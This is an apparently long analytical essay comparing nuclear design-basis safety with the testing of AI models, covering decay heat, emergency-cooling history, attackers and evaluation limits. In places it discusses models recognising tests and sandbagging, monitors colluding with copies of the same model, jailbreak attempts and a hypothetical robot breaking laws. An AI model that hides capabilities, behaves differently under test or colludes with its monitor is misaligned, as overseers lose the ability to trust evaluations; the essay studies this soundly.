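- Nuclear engineers built their version of defence in depth around physical properties of the plant, especially the operator's ability to make it safe by shutting it down.

For these reasons they prefer cybersecurity as a model. Like AI, and mostly unlike reactor safety, it involves rapidly changing systems, uncertainty about what can go wrong, and determined adversaries. When the paper appeared, software makers and researchers were disclosing about 20,000 new vulnerabilities a year, so nobody in the field could assume that the list of known vulnerabilities was complete.

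One method in cybersecurity is to list the techniques that attackers are known to use and prepare a defence against each. This is probably the field's nearest equivalent to a design basis. Ee and colleagues say it gives less protection against unknown risks, so they would combine it with general functions such as monitoring, access control and strong governance, which help against attacks nobody has seen before. The NRC's post-Fukushima requirement for portable pumps follows similar reasoning.

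The following argument combines points from these sources, though none of them makes it in full. The nuclear industry became complacent because people and institutions treated passing a list of design-basis accidents as the end of the matter. AI developers and their regulators also work in institutions, and have commercial and political reasons to treat a good test result the same way. The warning about complacency therefore applies to them even though models are very different from reactors. The technical differences help identify which of the nuclear industry's fixes would work for AI.

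This shows only that the warning could carry over. Whether it does depends on how similar the institutions are. AI companies don't have the long record without public harm that reassured the American industry, or neighbours like those Japanese officials were afraid to alarm. They face other pressures, such as competition, which may or may not have the same effect.

### The differences weaken the worry

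The best basis for a more optimistic view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They see AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades. They think nuclear power is the right comparison for AI accidents. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear plants, because an accident at a plant mainly harms the place that allowed the plant. Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments to have similar reasons to be careful about how people use AI.

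The following argument applies Narayanan and Kapoor's position to the design basis and combines it with a case often made for iterative deployment, the practice of releasing AI systems in stages and correcting them based on experience. It is a reconstruction, and they might not accept every step.

1. Complacency does the most damage when a mistake can stay hidden until a major accident.
2. AI systems make many small mistakes in public before anyone trusts them with decisions that could cause a catastrophe.
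3. Developers can correct or withdraw an AI system much faster than a utility can rebuild a plant.
4. The people who test models publish the limits of their tests, so a good result is less likely to stop others from worrying.
5. Society has other defences, which work even if the test result was wrong.

A mistaken result would therefore mislead fewer people, for less time, and do less harm than it would in the nuclear industry.

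The claim about small mistakes rests on how organisations adopt technology. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot asked to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the request literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner would immediately shut it down for redesign. They argue that a system must prove reliable in less important tasks before anyone gives it consequential ones, so one that lacks common sense would fail long before it could do much damage. Fukushima's owners could not learn from a series of small tsunamis in the same way.

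Real examples partly support this. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, and Narayanan and Kapoor think its developers had not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. In both cases testing missed a problem that looks obvious in hindsight, but users found it quickly and the stakes were low.

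In their third, less comforting example, the medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had apparently done well in Epic's internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly relying on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why organisations adopt complex AI slowly in safety-critical work. It also shows that organisations can trust a system before its small mistakes have come to light.

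"AI as Normal Technology" argues that markets and regulators can enforce caution, and its main evidence is self-driving cars. These cars needed more than two decades of gradual testing before they reached the road, because developers could not safely let them learn from crashes. Cruise, which deployed its cars more aggressively than its competitor Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. On this account, a company that relaxes its caution too soon suffers for it. In Cruise's case, however, regulators were watching and the crashes were easy to attribute to the cars.

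*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that no developer of evaluations claims that they perfectly reflect a model's capabilities. It praises Anthropic for acknowledging that it cannot fully trust any test to reveal everything a sophisticated model can do. It is hard to imagine TEPCO publicly saying the same about its tsunami calculations in 2008. But an organisation can admit that a test is imperfect and still rely on it when making decisions, and the essay accuses AI developers of doing this.

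Defences outside the model may be the most important part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They don't expect models to reliably refuse harmful requests, because whether a request is harmful often depends on context that the model lacks. For example, the same request for a persuasive email could be for marketing or fraud. They would rely mainly on email filters, secure browsers and staff training, and on screening the materials needed to make a biological weapon. If these defences work, safety depends much less on whether the developer tested the model correctly.

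The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, by the same pair, argues that policies to stop dangerous AI from spreading are brittle because they rely on "a single chokepoint", and that spreading defences across society is safer. The decision to release a model on the basis of its test results is arguably a chokepoint too. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the same project, Narayanan says that in preparing for catastrophic risks "we have work to do but we're on track".

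The argument depends heavily on small failures coming before large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI might advance so suddenly that institutions have no time to adapt. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, producing models capable enough to overturn most judgements about what AI can't do. If this prediction is right, a developer might get little useful warning from the failures of earlier systems.

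Deliberate misuse is a problem for the argument even if progress is gradual. Developers learn about accidents from public mistakes, but someone planning an attack has good reason to practise in private. For this threat, the optimistic case has to rely almost entirely on defences outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, and they do not claim to have shown that the risk of a catastrophically misaligned system is zero. They call this risk "speculative", meaning that further research could establish whether it exists.

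### The differences strengthen the worry

Collman and colleagues argue that people who build a bridge can estimate beforehand how bad a failure would be, but developers of advanced AI can't set such bounds because they can only guess at a model's properties in advance. Experts can list plausible disasters and warning signs, but the list will be incomplete, and Collman and colleagues expect some outcomes that nobody could have put on it. By contrast, they write, to run a nuclear plant legally, an operator needs such a deep understanding of the mechanisms and so many redundant protections that it can often recover even from several unprecedented failures.

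The authors speak for themselves and not for MIRI as a whole. They reviewed safety policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dating from December 2023 to March 2025. Developers have since revised some of these policies, so particular criticisms may be out of date, but the general objection to lists doesn't depend on the wording of any one version.

Collman and colleagues object to approaches such as Google DeepMind's search for the minimal set of capabilities behind each foreseeable harm, because there may be no such set. For an engineered pathogen, they suggest, a model might need only excellent practical knowledge of biology, or an exceptional ability to learn new skills, or great skill at long-term planning and delegation. A tester who checked only for the first would miss the other two. And because a model's abilities tend to improve together, a model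 that has crossed one listed threshold may also have crossed others that nobody thought to list.

Collman and colleagues also found that developers could leave out a hazard because it was poorly understood. Anthropic's March 2025 policy recognised highly persuasive models as a potential risk but made no commitments about them, on the grounds that the company did not yet understand this ability well enough. Yet in the same policy, Anthropic said it would make a compelling case that no threat it had left unevaluated carried substantial risk. Collman and colleagues call extreme persuasiveness an obvious counterexample. If developers list only the hazards they understand, those who understand less will have shorter lists that are easier to pass.

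Unlike a reactor, a capable model might interfere with its own safety analysis. Collman and colleagues expect highly capable models to be able to underperform deliberately on dangerous-capability tests. If so, the tests would be least reliable for the models that most need testing. Collman and colleagues also warn that testers may have only a short time, or none, to detect a given ability before models learn to hide it.

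One view is that developers should estimate the total risk, including the risk from hazards nobody has identified. They would also state how often they expect their tests to miss something, how reliable their safeguards are, and how much risk they are willing to accept. Even a rough estimate would give critics something to challenge. This is reasonable, but the nuclear record suggests caution, since TEPCO's 2006 estimate made a large tsunami look too rare to plan for.

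Khlaaf and Myers West reach a similar conclusion about confidence from a different starting point. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean weakening the meanings of established safety engineering terms. Their paper is mainly about military uses of AI, though they note that military safety standards can influence civilian ones.

The term "safety case" is one of Khlaaf and Myers West's examples. In established practice, engineers write a safety case to show that a system meets a level of risk that others have already set. In its policy, Google DeepMind instead described using a safety case to set a target for the strength of safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West object that a safety case should show that a system meets its target, not produce the target. If it does both, the same people can choose the standard and decide whether they have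 met it.

Khlaaf and Myers West make the same complaint about "red-teaming". In cybersecurity, it means staging a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for trying to get harmful answers out of a model and then adjusting the safeguards. That may be worth doing, but it tests much less. They also doubt that anyone can evaluate a general-purpose model for safety in the abstract. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, not vehicles in general.

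Khlaaf and Myers West fear that the officials responsible for managing risk, especially in the armed forces, will assume that a system described in borrowed safety terms meets the standards they associate with those terms. They may then approve systems that have only "a veneer of safety". This is close to the second link in the worry about complacency, in which people read a pass as proof of safety. In the nuclear industry, people exaggerated what a real analysis had established. On this account, using the vocabulary of nuclear safety for AI could produce the same confidence with much less analysis behind it.

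The two groups of critics disagree about existential risk from AI. Collman and colleagues believe that superintelligent AI would most likely lead to disaster, while Khlaaf and Myers West regard existential risk as speculative and think that talk of it has helped companies to lower standards. They also disagree about the remedy, since an estimate of the total risk from a general-purpose system is the kind of general assessment that Khlaaf and Myers West consider unworkable. Both groups think developers claim more than their evidence supports, and this agreement is more persuasive because they agree on little else.

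Their points can be combined into an argument about the design basis that neither group makes. A list of hazards protects people only against those its writers could foresee. Nuclear engineers understood well how a core behaves when they wrote their list, and they still left out important hazards. AI developers understand their systems far less well, some of those systems may be able to influence the tests, and the words used to describe the results suggest more rigour than there has been. Passing the tests therefore justifies less confidence in an AI system than it did in a reactor, though it may sound just as reassuring.

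Understanding the machine did not protect the nuclear industry from complacency, and it may even have encouraged it. Before Three Mile Island, analysts underestimated what operators might do, and before Fukushima, TEPCO underestimated the tsunami risk. These were the main mistakes, and neither was about the physics of the core. People who know they don't understand their machine may be more careful, but only if they act as though they don't understand it.

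### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement is about facts. People who value the nuclear comparison as a warning can accept almost any findings, since these would mostly affect which remedies they recommend. For the other two views, the answers to four questions matter a great deal.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that test scores usually exaggerate a model's real-world effect. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that is little evidence that it could practise law. Collman and colleagues argue that a test gives a lower bound on a model's abilities, because later users may get more out of the model. Both could be right, since a high exam score can overstate how useful a model is even if a low score on a dangerous-capability test can understate how much it could help a determined attacker. A developer who relies on a low score needs to know how large that understatement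 could be.

It also matters whether the hazard changes in response to the test. Analysing a coolant pipe doesn't change how it breaks, but attackers look for whatever the defenders left out. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Collman and colleagues about whether defenders will still be able to detect deception as models become more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and think defenders have the advantage because they can examine a model's internals and use AI to help them. Collman and colleagues doubt that this will work against a model more capable than its monitor, and they worry that a monitor that is a copy of the same model might collude with it.

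The two sides draw opposite conclusions from how fast AI changes. Frequent updates let a developer fix a problem soon after finding it, but they can also make last month's test results irrelevant. The 2023 version of OpenAI's policy called for new evaluations whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. Collman and colleagues objected that nobody could know whether a smaller increase, such as 50%, might also produce a dangerous new ability. How long a result remains valid is partly an empirical question, which researchers could study by testing successive versions of the same system.

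Finally, it is unclear how people read the results and how quickly they correct mistakes. Testers may state the limits of their work clearly in a technical document that the official who buys the system never reads. The optimistic case also assumes that outsiders see the small failures, but users can't find failures in a system they don't have. Kierans and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods to speed up their own research, with less and less human oversight and out of sight of regulators.

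## Whether the hazard can be bounded: reactor physics and learned capabilities

Before a reactor is built, engineers can calculate how much heat its fuel will give off at any moment after shutdown. AI developers have no similar way to calculate how much harm a trained model could enable. This is probably the clearest technical reason to trust a set of AI tests less than a nuclear design basis. But tests of emergency cooling in the early 1970s gave nuclear engineers an unpleasant surprise, and they could not calculate what a plant's operators might do.

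### The heat in a stopped reactor

When a uranium atom splits in a reactor, it releases about 200 million electronvolts (a unit of energy used for single atoms) as heat. Most of this heat appears at once, but about 13 million electronvolts come later, as the radioactive fragments decay. A reactor that has run steadily for a long time therefore gets about 6.5% of its heat from decay, and this heat continues after the chain reaction stops.

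A formula that textbooks credit to the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner gives the approximate decay heat P:

P = 0.0622 × P₀ × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P₀ is the reactor's power before shutdown, T is how long it had been running, and t is the time since shutdown, with both times in seconds. The first term in the brackets describes a reactor that had been running forever. The second subtracts the heat of the fragments that the real reactor never produced, because it ran for only T seconds.

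For a reactor that has produced 3,000 MW of heat for a year, or about 31.5 million seconds, the term in brackets one second after shutdown is 1 − 0.032, or 0.968. Multiplying this by 0.0622 and 3,000 MW gives about 181 MW. The last column of the table shows how much cold water would have to boil at normal air pressure to carry this heat away.

| Time since shutdown | First term | Second term | Decay heat | Share of full power | Water needed per second |
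|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.000 | 0.032 | 181 MW | 6.0% | 70 kg |
| 1 hour | 0.194 | 0.032 | 30 MW | 1.0% | 12 kg |
| 1 day | 0.103 | 0.032 | 13 MW | 0.4% | 5 kg |

The formula is only an approximation. Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat* notes that neither of the papers usually cited for it seems to contain it. The constant varies from book to book, which changes the answer by several percent. For used fuel, Argonne expects such formulas to overestimate decay heat by a factor of two at most. Soon after shutdown, the formula can give too low a figure, since a common estimate for one hour is higher, at 1.5% of full power, or 45 MW. Touran (2011), an engineer's introduction to the subject, gives 6–7% immediately after shutdown, which is close to the first row. Designers can use more detailed methods, such as the decay-heat standard from ISO (2022), and add a margin.

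Once the chain reaction has stopped, the fuel's heat comes from fission fragments already in it, and no earthquake, sabotage or operator error can make them give off more. Very hot cladding can also add heat by reacting with steam, but enough water at the right time prevents this. An engineer can therefore choose a pump for the worst case, double its capacity to be safe, and know that it is big enough.

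The predictability of a reactor's heat after shutdown also helps with accidents that nobody has listed. The portable pumps that American plants bought after Fukushima are useful because the heat a reactor produces a day after shutdown doesn't depend on what caused the blackout.

### What a low score can establish

A developer chooses a model's design, training data and training method but doesn't specify its abilities directly. The developer has to test the trained model to find out what it can do. The consultancy Adelard considered what this means for safety in a study for the UK's nuclear regulator, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). The study covers AI that nuclear sites might use, for example to predict when equipment needs maintenance or to guide a robot through a contaminated building.

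Adelard points out that if engineers could state the right output for every possible input, they could probably write an ordinary program and would not need AI. With a learned system, the training examples take the place of a specification. Engineers can't trace a mistake back to somebody's decision, as they could in a conventional program. Retraining the model to correct one error may also change its behaviour on unrelated inputs.

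An engineer who has tested a pipe at two pressures can usually work out what it will do at a pressure in between. According to Adelard, an AI model's outputs are often too irregular for testers to do the same, and there are far too many possible inputs to try them all.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) quantifies the value of understanding a system. If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing is only about even. Makers of commercial aircraft must show that a catastrophic failure will occur less than once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

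Aircraft makers can meet this standard because they also know how their systems work. If examining the design has made them 95% confident that it contains no faults, 1,000 hours without failure are enough to predict about 10,000 more, ten times as many as the test alone would support. Bloomfield and Rushby think that nobody can currently understand learned systems well enough to claim this benefit. They add that the usual AI benchmarks aren't statistically valid tests, which would require a random sample of the situations the system will meet in use.

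Those calculations are about how often a system fails in normal use. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have a harder task, because they want to know the most a model could do for someone who is trying hard. A successful attempt shows that the model has the capability. When an attempt fails, the model may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have written a poor prompt, left out a useful tool or stopped too soon. The model might also have underperformed deliberately. Better elicitation makes these other explanations less likely, but the evaluators cannot tell when they have reached the model's limit.

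A model's test results can also depend on the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its moves. A model might solve 60% of a set of puzzles with a plain harness, but nearly all of them with one that helps it keep track of what it has already tried.

The lower score might be fairer for comparing companies, if the plain harness favoured no developer's model. But the higher score matters more for assessing misuse, because an attacker would use the best software available. Testers who tried only the plain harness could easily conclude that the model couldn't solve 40% of the puzzles. Even the higher score wouldn't show the model's limit, because a model that solves nearly all the puzzles might also solve harder ones.

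Evaluators can also run out of tasks that are hard enough. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026, METR warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, it published three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider the figures robust.

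Physics sets some limits on a model, such as how many words its hardware can produce per second. But this limit is much too loose to be reassuring, because a few pages of correct instructions might be all someone needs to make a weapon.

### A machine with no fixed job

Even a perfectly transparent model would be hard to analyse if people could use it for almost anything. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain why by dividing the engineering of a critical system, such as an autopilot, into eight steps:

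1. Describe the environment in which the system will work.
2. State what the system has to do there.
3. Look for ways in which the two together could lead to harm.
4. Set safety requirements, including acceptable failure rates.
5. Check that these requirements deal with all the hazards.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the finished system meets the requirements.
8. Put the whole argument for its safety together.

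The nuclear design basis appears under the third step, as the worst environmental conditions a plant must be able to handle. This step depends on the first two. A nuclear plant's designers know that it will make electricity, what fuel it will use and where it will stand, so they can ask what might go wrong there.

Bloomfield and Rushby find that learned systems in general cause difficulty at steps 6 and 7, because nobody knows in detail how they work. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on, cause a separate difficulty at steps 1 to 5. The developer doesn't know where people will use the model, what for, or what other software will surround it.

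It is hard to explain how a general-purpose AI system works, and hard to list every harm that could result from its use. Either difficulty can occur without the other. Doctors can list what would happen if an AI system that reads X-rays missed a tumour or reported one that wasn't there, even if nobody can explain how the system reads them. Engineers understand an ordinary computer's circuits, but nobody could list every harm that people might do with it.

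Giving the system a specific job makes the second problem easier. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an application that gives medical advice has no need to query its underlying model about how to make chemical weapons, so its designers can make sure it can't. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest imagining an incompetent or malicious person doing the same job. Microsoft could have done this for Tay, a 2016 chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Within a day, malicious users had taught it to make racist remarks, and Microsoft had to shut it down.

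Adelard notes that the requirements for AI systems tend to be vague even when the task is simple. The designers of a system that finds people in images, for example, may not have decided whether a face on a poster counts as a person.

The developer of a general-purpose model can't repeat this exercise for every product someone might build with it. Most developers concentrate on a few extreme cases, such as biological weapons. Bloomfield and Rushby call this plausible, and they see it in the commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. But the companies did not explain why they had chosen those hazards. Researchers who started from healthcare, law and education produced a very different list, which included unfairness and economic harm.

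The record of commercial aviation suggests that the list of hazards matters more than the opacity of the machine. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to flawed requirements, often due to a missed or underestimated hazard. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, nobody had properly dealt with the danger that one faulty sensor could feed its flight-control software false readings. Engineers still misjudge the hazards of a well-understood machine with a single purpose, so developers of general-purpose systems should expect to do worse.

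### When emergency cooling failed in the laboratory

Nuclear engineers have not always understood their safety systems well. Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promoted nuclear power in the United States and regulated its safety. By 1966 it had realised that the containment building around a large reactor might not hold if the core melted. From then on, safety depended heavily on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested in a real accident. J. Samuel Walker describes what followed in *Containing the Atom* (1992), one of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official histories.

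In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four tests on a small model of a reactor. Its electrically heated core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power plant. They let the cooling water escape, as it would through a broken pipe, and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the break.

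The model differed from a real reactor in important ways, including its single cooling loop. Commercial plants had two to four, which gave the water more routes to the core. But engineers had not expected this result from the methods they used to predict how emergency cooling would perform. One of the scientists was fairly sure that the system would flood a real core but admitted that they couldn't "quantify the margin of safety". According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, many of the people the Idaho researchers briefed in Washington did not want to believe that the results applied to large reactors.

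Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that the cladding around the fuel became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 °F or 35 minutes at 1,950 °F. Brittle cladding can shatter, which may leave the core in a shape that water can't cool. Reactor manufacturers had claimed that the cladding would survive as long as it stayed below 2,700 °F.

The AEC tried to keep the results private, but the *Washington Post* reported on the Idaho tests in May 1971. In June the agency issued interim criteria before its task force had finished. The criteria limited the cladding temperature to 2,300 °F. They also required designers to assume that all the emergency water injected while the reactor was losing pressure, a quarter to a third of the total, would be lost. Some plants would have to cut power, by an estimated 2% at Indian Point II in New York and 7 or 8% at Turkey Point in Florida.

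The AEC opened a general rulemaking on 30 November 1971, according to Environmental Law Reporter (1975). In December, the board considering Indian Point II's operating licence announced that it lacked enough information to grant one. The rulemaking hearings ran from January 1972 to July 1973. Ford and Kendall (1974), who wrote the critics' account, list the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a consortium of 18 utilities, and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups.

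The criteria that came out of the hearings included the 2,200 °F limit that still applies. The NRC's later history, *No Undue Risk*, reports that the criteria were strict enough to make some manufacturers redesign their fuel and one utility close an old plant. In the late 1970s and 1980s, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small working reactor. Walker concludes that the technical questions eventually proved resolvable.

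Reactors in 1971 were therefore less different from today's AI than reactors are now. Engineers could calculate from physics how much heat they had to remove, but not whether the cooling water would reach the core. They gained much of their understanding through years of expensive research after they had built plants. Researchers might one day understand trained models too, though Bloomfield and Rushby consider current proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI speculative.

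Still, the physics the AEC knew gave it good ways to deal with what it didn't know. It could leave the water that might be lost out of its calculations and check whether the rest was enough. It could also order a plant to run at lower power. Decay heat is proportional to the reactor's power, so a plant that cuts its power by 5% has 5% less decay heat to remove. An AI developer can restrict a model's tools or computing budget, but has no formula for how much this reduces the danger.

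The episode also provides evidence that licensing encouraged complacency, at least among budget officials. In the late 1960s, the government's Bureau of the Budget asked the AEC why spending on safety research should keep growing when the agency was licensing so many reactors as safe. The AEC answered that many safety questions were still open. But its spending on research into ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from over $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, partly because it gave priority to a newer type of reactor.

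### Stopping the reactor and running it

The decay-heat formula assumes that the chain reaction has stopped, and stopping it depends on machinery. In 1980 one of the reactors at Browns Ferry in Alabama only partly shut down when it was supposed to. David Okrent, a nuclear engineer at the University of California, wrote afterwards in *New Trends in Safety Design and Analysis* (1980) that analysts had probably applied probabilistic methods to the shutdown system more than to any other, and that the industry had vigorously defended its reliability. A major risk study had identified the weakness but dismissed it as very unlikely.

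At Three Mile Island the chain reaction stopped, and engineers could have calculated the heat that remained. Much of the core melted because operators cut back the emergency cooling. Engineers had no equation for how badly a person could misread a control panel. After the accident, Okrent thought analysts should ask whether operators would have the information and knowledge to handle a complex accident without making it worse. *No Undue Risk* confirms that regulators had previously concentrated on hardware failures.

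Bloomfield and Rushby include Three Mile Island and Fukushima among accidents in which parts of a system interacted unexpectedly. They say such accidents often happen because engineers draw the system's boundary too narrowly, leaving out the people and organisations around the machine. They expect AI to make the right boundary harder to draw, since a system that uses ordinary language becomes more deeply involved in what people do.

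A nuclear plant with its staff is thus unpredictable in some of the same ways as an AI system with its users. The main difference is that the reactor itself is more predictable than an AI model. The operators at Three Mile Island could not increase the decay heat, whatever they did, and engineers could estimate how quickly someone had to restore the cooling. Nobody can make a similar estimate for a model and a determined user.

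### Forecasting from past models

One reply is that AI is more predictable than this comparison suggests. Models as a group have improved fairly steadily, even though nobody can calculate what a particular model will be able to do. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. A developer could use such a trend to estimate when its models will reach a capability threshold and prepare the safeguards beforehand. The estimate would be useful even if it were wrong by several months.

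But the trend is much less precise than the decay-heat formula. If METR starts the fit in 2024, the doubling time falls to 89 days. Over a year, the slower rate would multiply the time horizon by about 3.6 and the faster one by about 17. METR has since reduced some of the recent values by up to 20%, but the trend remains imprecise. The forecast also covers only average performance on METR's chosen tasks, most of which involve software or related work. A model could match the forecast exactly and still be unexpectedly good at another task, such as planning work with a pathogen.

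A better nuclear comparison for these trends is TEPCO's tsunami estimates, which also relied on a record of past events and proved too low. Nuclear engineers also had physical laws for the core, whereas AI developers have only past records.

### Effects on the complacency argument

The difference in understanding matters most for the first two of the five links in the worry about complacency. The list for a general-purpose system leaves out more than a reactor's does, because the people who write it can't start from a known use in a known setting. Treating a pass as proof of safety is also a bigger mistake with AI. A plant that passes its pipe-break analysis has a calculated margin under stated assumptions, whereas nobody knows how far a model's low score falls below what a better-equipped tester could have achieved.

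The lack of a bound also makes it harder to protect against hazards that nobody has listed. Bloomfield and Rushby favour "guards", simpler systems that monitor an AI component and can overrule it, so that safety depends less on the component. Guards suit a reactor well because a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity show whether the core is within safe limits. No comparable set of measurements exists for a conversation with a general-purpose model. Because the guard must interpret the request, it often has to be an AI system too, and it may then share the model's weaknesses. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend using several guards of different kinds, and building the last one from conventional software where possible.

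The fourth link is that poor understanding may also make warnings easier to dismiss. Sceptics in Washington could argue that the Idaho model was too small and simple to show much about a real reactor, and they were partly right. An AI developer can similarly blame an alarming result on an artificial test or an unusual harness, and will sometimes be right. Settling such an argument takes a more realistic test. The AEC started planning one in the 1960s, but researchers did not run it until the late 1970s.

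## Whether the hazard responds to the test: attackers and strategic models

The 2011 tsunami would have been just as high whatever wall TEPCO had built. A person planning an attack, however, can study the defences and choose an unguarded route, so gaps in a list of scenarios become more dangerous. A capable AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which makes the results less trustworthy even for the scenarios on the list.

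### How quickly an attacker finds a gap

Suppose a developer's tests and safeguards cover 95% of the ways in which some kind of disaster could begin. If chance picks one scenario, it falls outside the list 5% of the time. But an attacker may be able to try one scenario after another until something works. The probability that n tries all land on covered scenarios is 0.95 multiplied by itself n times, so the probability of finding at least one gap is:

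1 − 0.95^n

If the list covers 95% of scenarios and an attacker tries scenarios independently at random, the attacker has about a 64% chance of finding at least one uncovered scenario in 20 tries and about a 99% chance in 100. Reducing the chance to 5% for 100 tries would require the list to cover about 99.95% of scenarios, which means adding roughly 99 of every 100 scenarios it currently misses.

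The formula assumes that the tries are independent, so failing at one scenario doesn't change the chance of succeeding at the next. Real attempts are rarely independent. The table shows how the answer changes under other assumptions, all starting from the same 5% chance on the first try.

| Assumption | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Tries are independent | 64% | 99% |
| Every five tries are versions of the same idea | 19% | 64% |
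| There are 100 scenarios, five of them uncovered, and the attacker never repeats one | 68% | 100% |
| The list is equally likely to cover everything or only 90% | 44% | 50% |

An unimaginative attacker wastes most of the tries, and a methodical one does slightly better than the formula predicts. In the last row, the risk falls by half because attackers can't find gaps that don't exist. The table leaves out the worst case, an attacker who already knows where the gaps are and needs only one try.

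Storms and equipment failures also recur, and each one could expose something the design-basis list left out. But unlike attackers, storms don't come faster or concentrate on a weak point after one nearly causes a disaster. An attacker who finds a gap may still not cause a disaster, because general protections may work or the attacker may fail at a later step.

### Attackers at nuclear plants

Reactors face attackers as well as passive hazards. Section 73.1 of the NRC's regulations sets out a design basis threat, the attacker a nuclear site must be able to defend against. For a power plant, the rule describes well-trained people who are willing to die and know which equipment to destroy. They may have automatic weapons, explosives and an employee's help, and they may enter at several points at once. The rule also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The NRC keeps the exact numbers secret,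 which makes it harder for real attackers to bring slightly more force than the guards have prepared for.

The NRC holds a mock attack at each plant at least once every three years. A trained team with imitation weapons tries to reach enough equipment to damage the core, and the guards try to stop it. The exercise tests the defences against people looking for weaknesses, which a calculation does not do. But the plant knows in advance when the exercise will take place, because a surprise attack on armed guards would be dangerous. The guards may therefore be more alert than usual, much as a model may behave better when it detects a test.

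This list has gaps as well. The NRC strengthened the design basis threat after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but in 2007 it decided not to include a deliberate crash by a large aircraft. It considered defending against such a crash the job of the military and the aviation authorities. Two years later it required designers of new reactors to assess such a crash as a beyond-design-basis event.

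The NRC also kept sabotage out of the probabilistic risk analysis it used to look for other weaknesses. In its Safety Goal Policy from the mid-1980s, the agency explained that it saw "no basis on which to provide a measure of risk" for sabotage or the theft of nuclear material, so it left both to fixed rules (quoted in Smith, Youngblood and colleagues, 2021, *Treatment of uncertainties for security-related design aspects of advanced reactors*).

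The probability of an attack depends on the defences. If a plant reinforces its main gate, attackers become more likely to come over the fence. Pipe breaks don't shift in this way, since strengthening one weld doesn't make a pipe more likely to break at another, so past breaks are some guide to future ones. Serious attacks on plants have also been too rare to provide useful statistics. The NRC therefore assumes that the attack happens, as it assumes that the largest pipe breaks, and asks whether the defences hold. Smith and colleagues discuss ways of extending risk analysis to security, including a method that considers both how difficult each scenario would be for an attacker and how bad its consequences would be.

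Both industries therefore have to plan for people who look for gaps. The biggest difference is how many attempts those people get. An armed group probably gets one chance to attack a reactor, and its members risk their lives. Someone trying to misuse a chatbot can make hundreds of attempts in an evening at almost no risk or expense.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that getting harmful answers out of models has become harder, but attempts still sometimes succeed. A developer can reduce the number of attempts by watching for repeated ones and closing the accounts responsible, but it can't do this when people run an openly released model on their own computers.

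A test may also miss gaps because it differs too much from real misuse. In a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Even thousands of such tests could cover only the first message of a longer attack.

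### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It becomes a problem if the model then behaves differently. A model might follow rules more carefully during a test than in ordinary use, or deliberately score below its ability on a test of dangerous capabilities, which researchers call strategic underperformance or sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues define such abilities by what a system observably does, without assuming that it is conscious.

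Suppose a model breaks a certain rule in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the testers will measure a rate of only 2%. Running ten times as many tests would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 10%.

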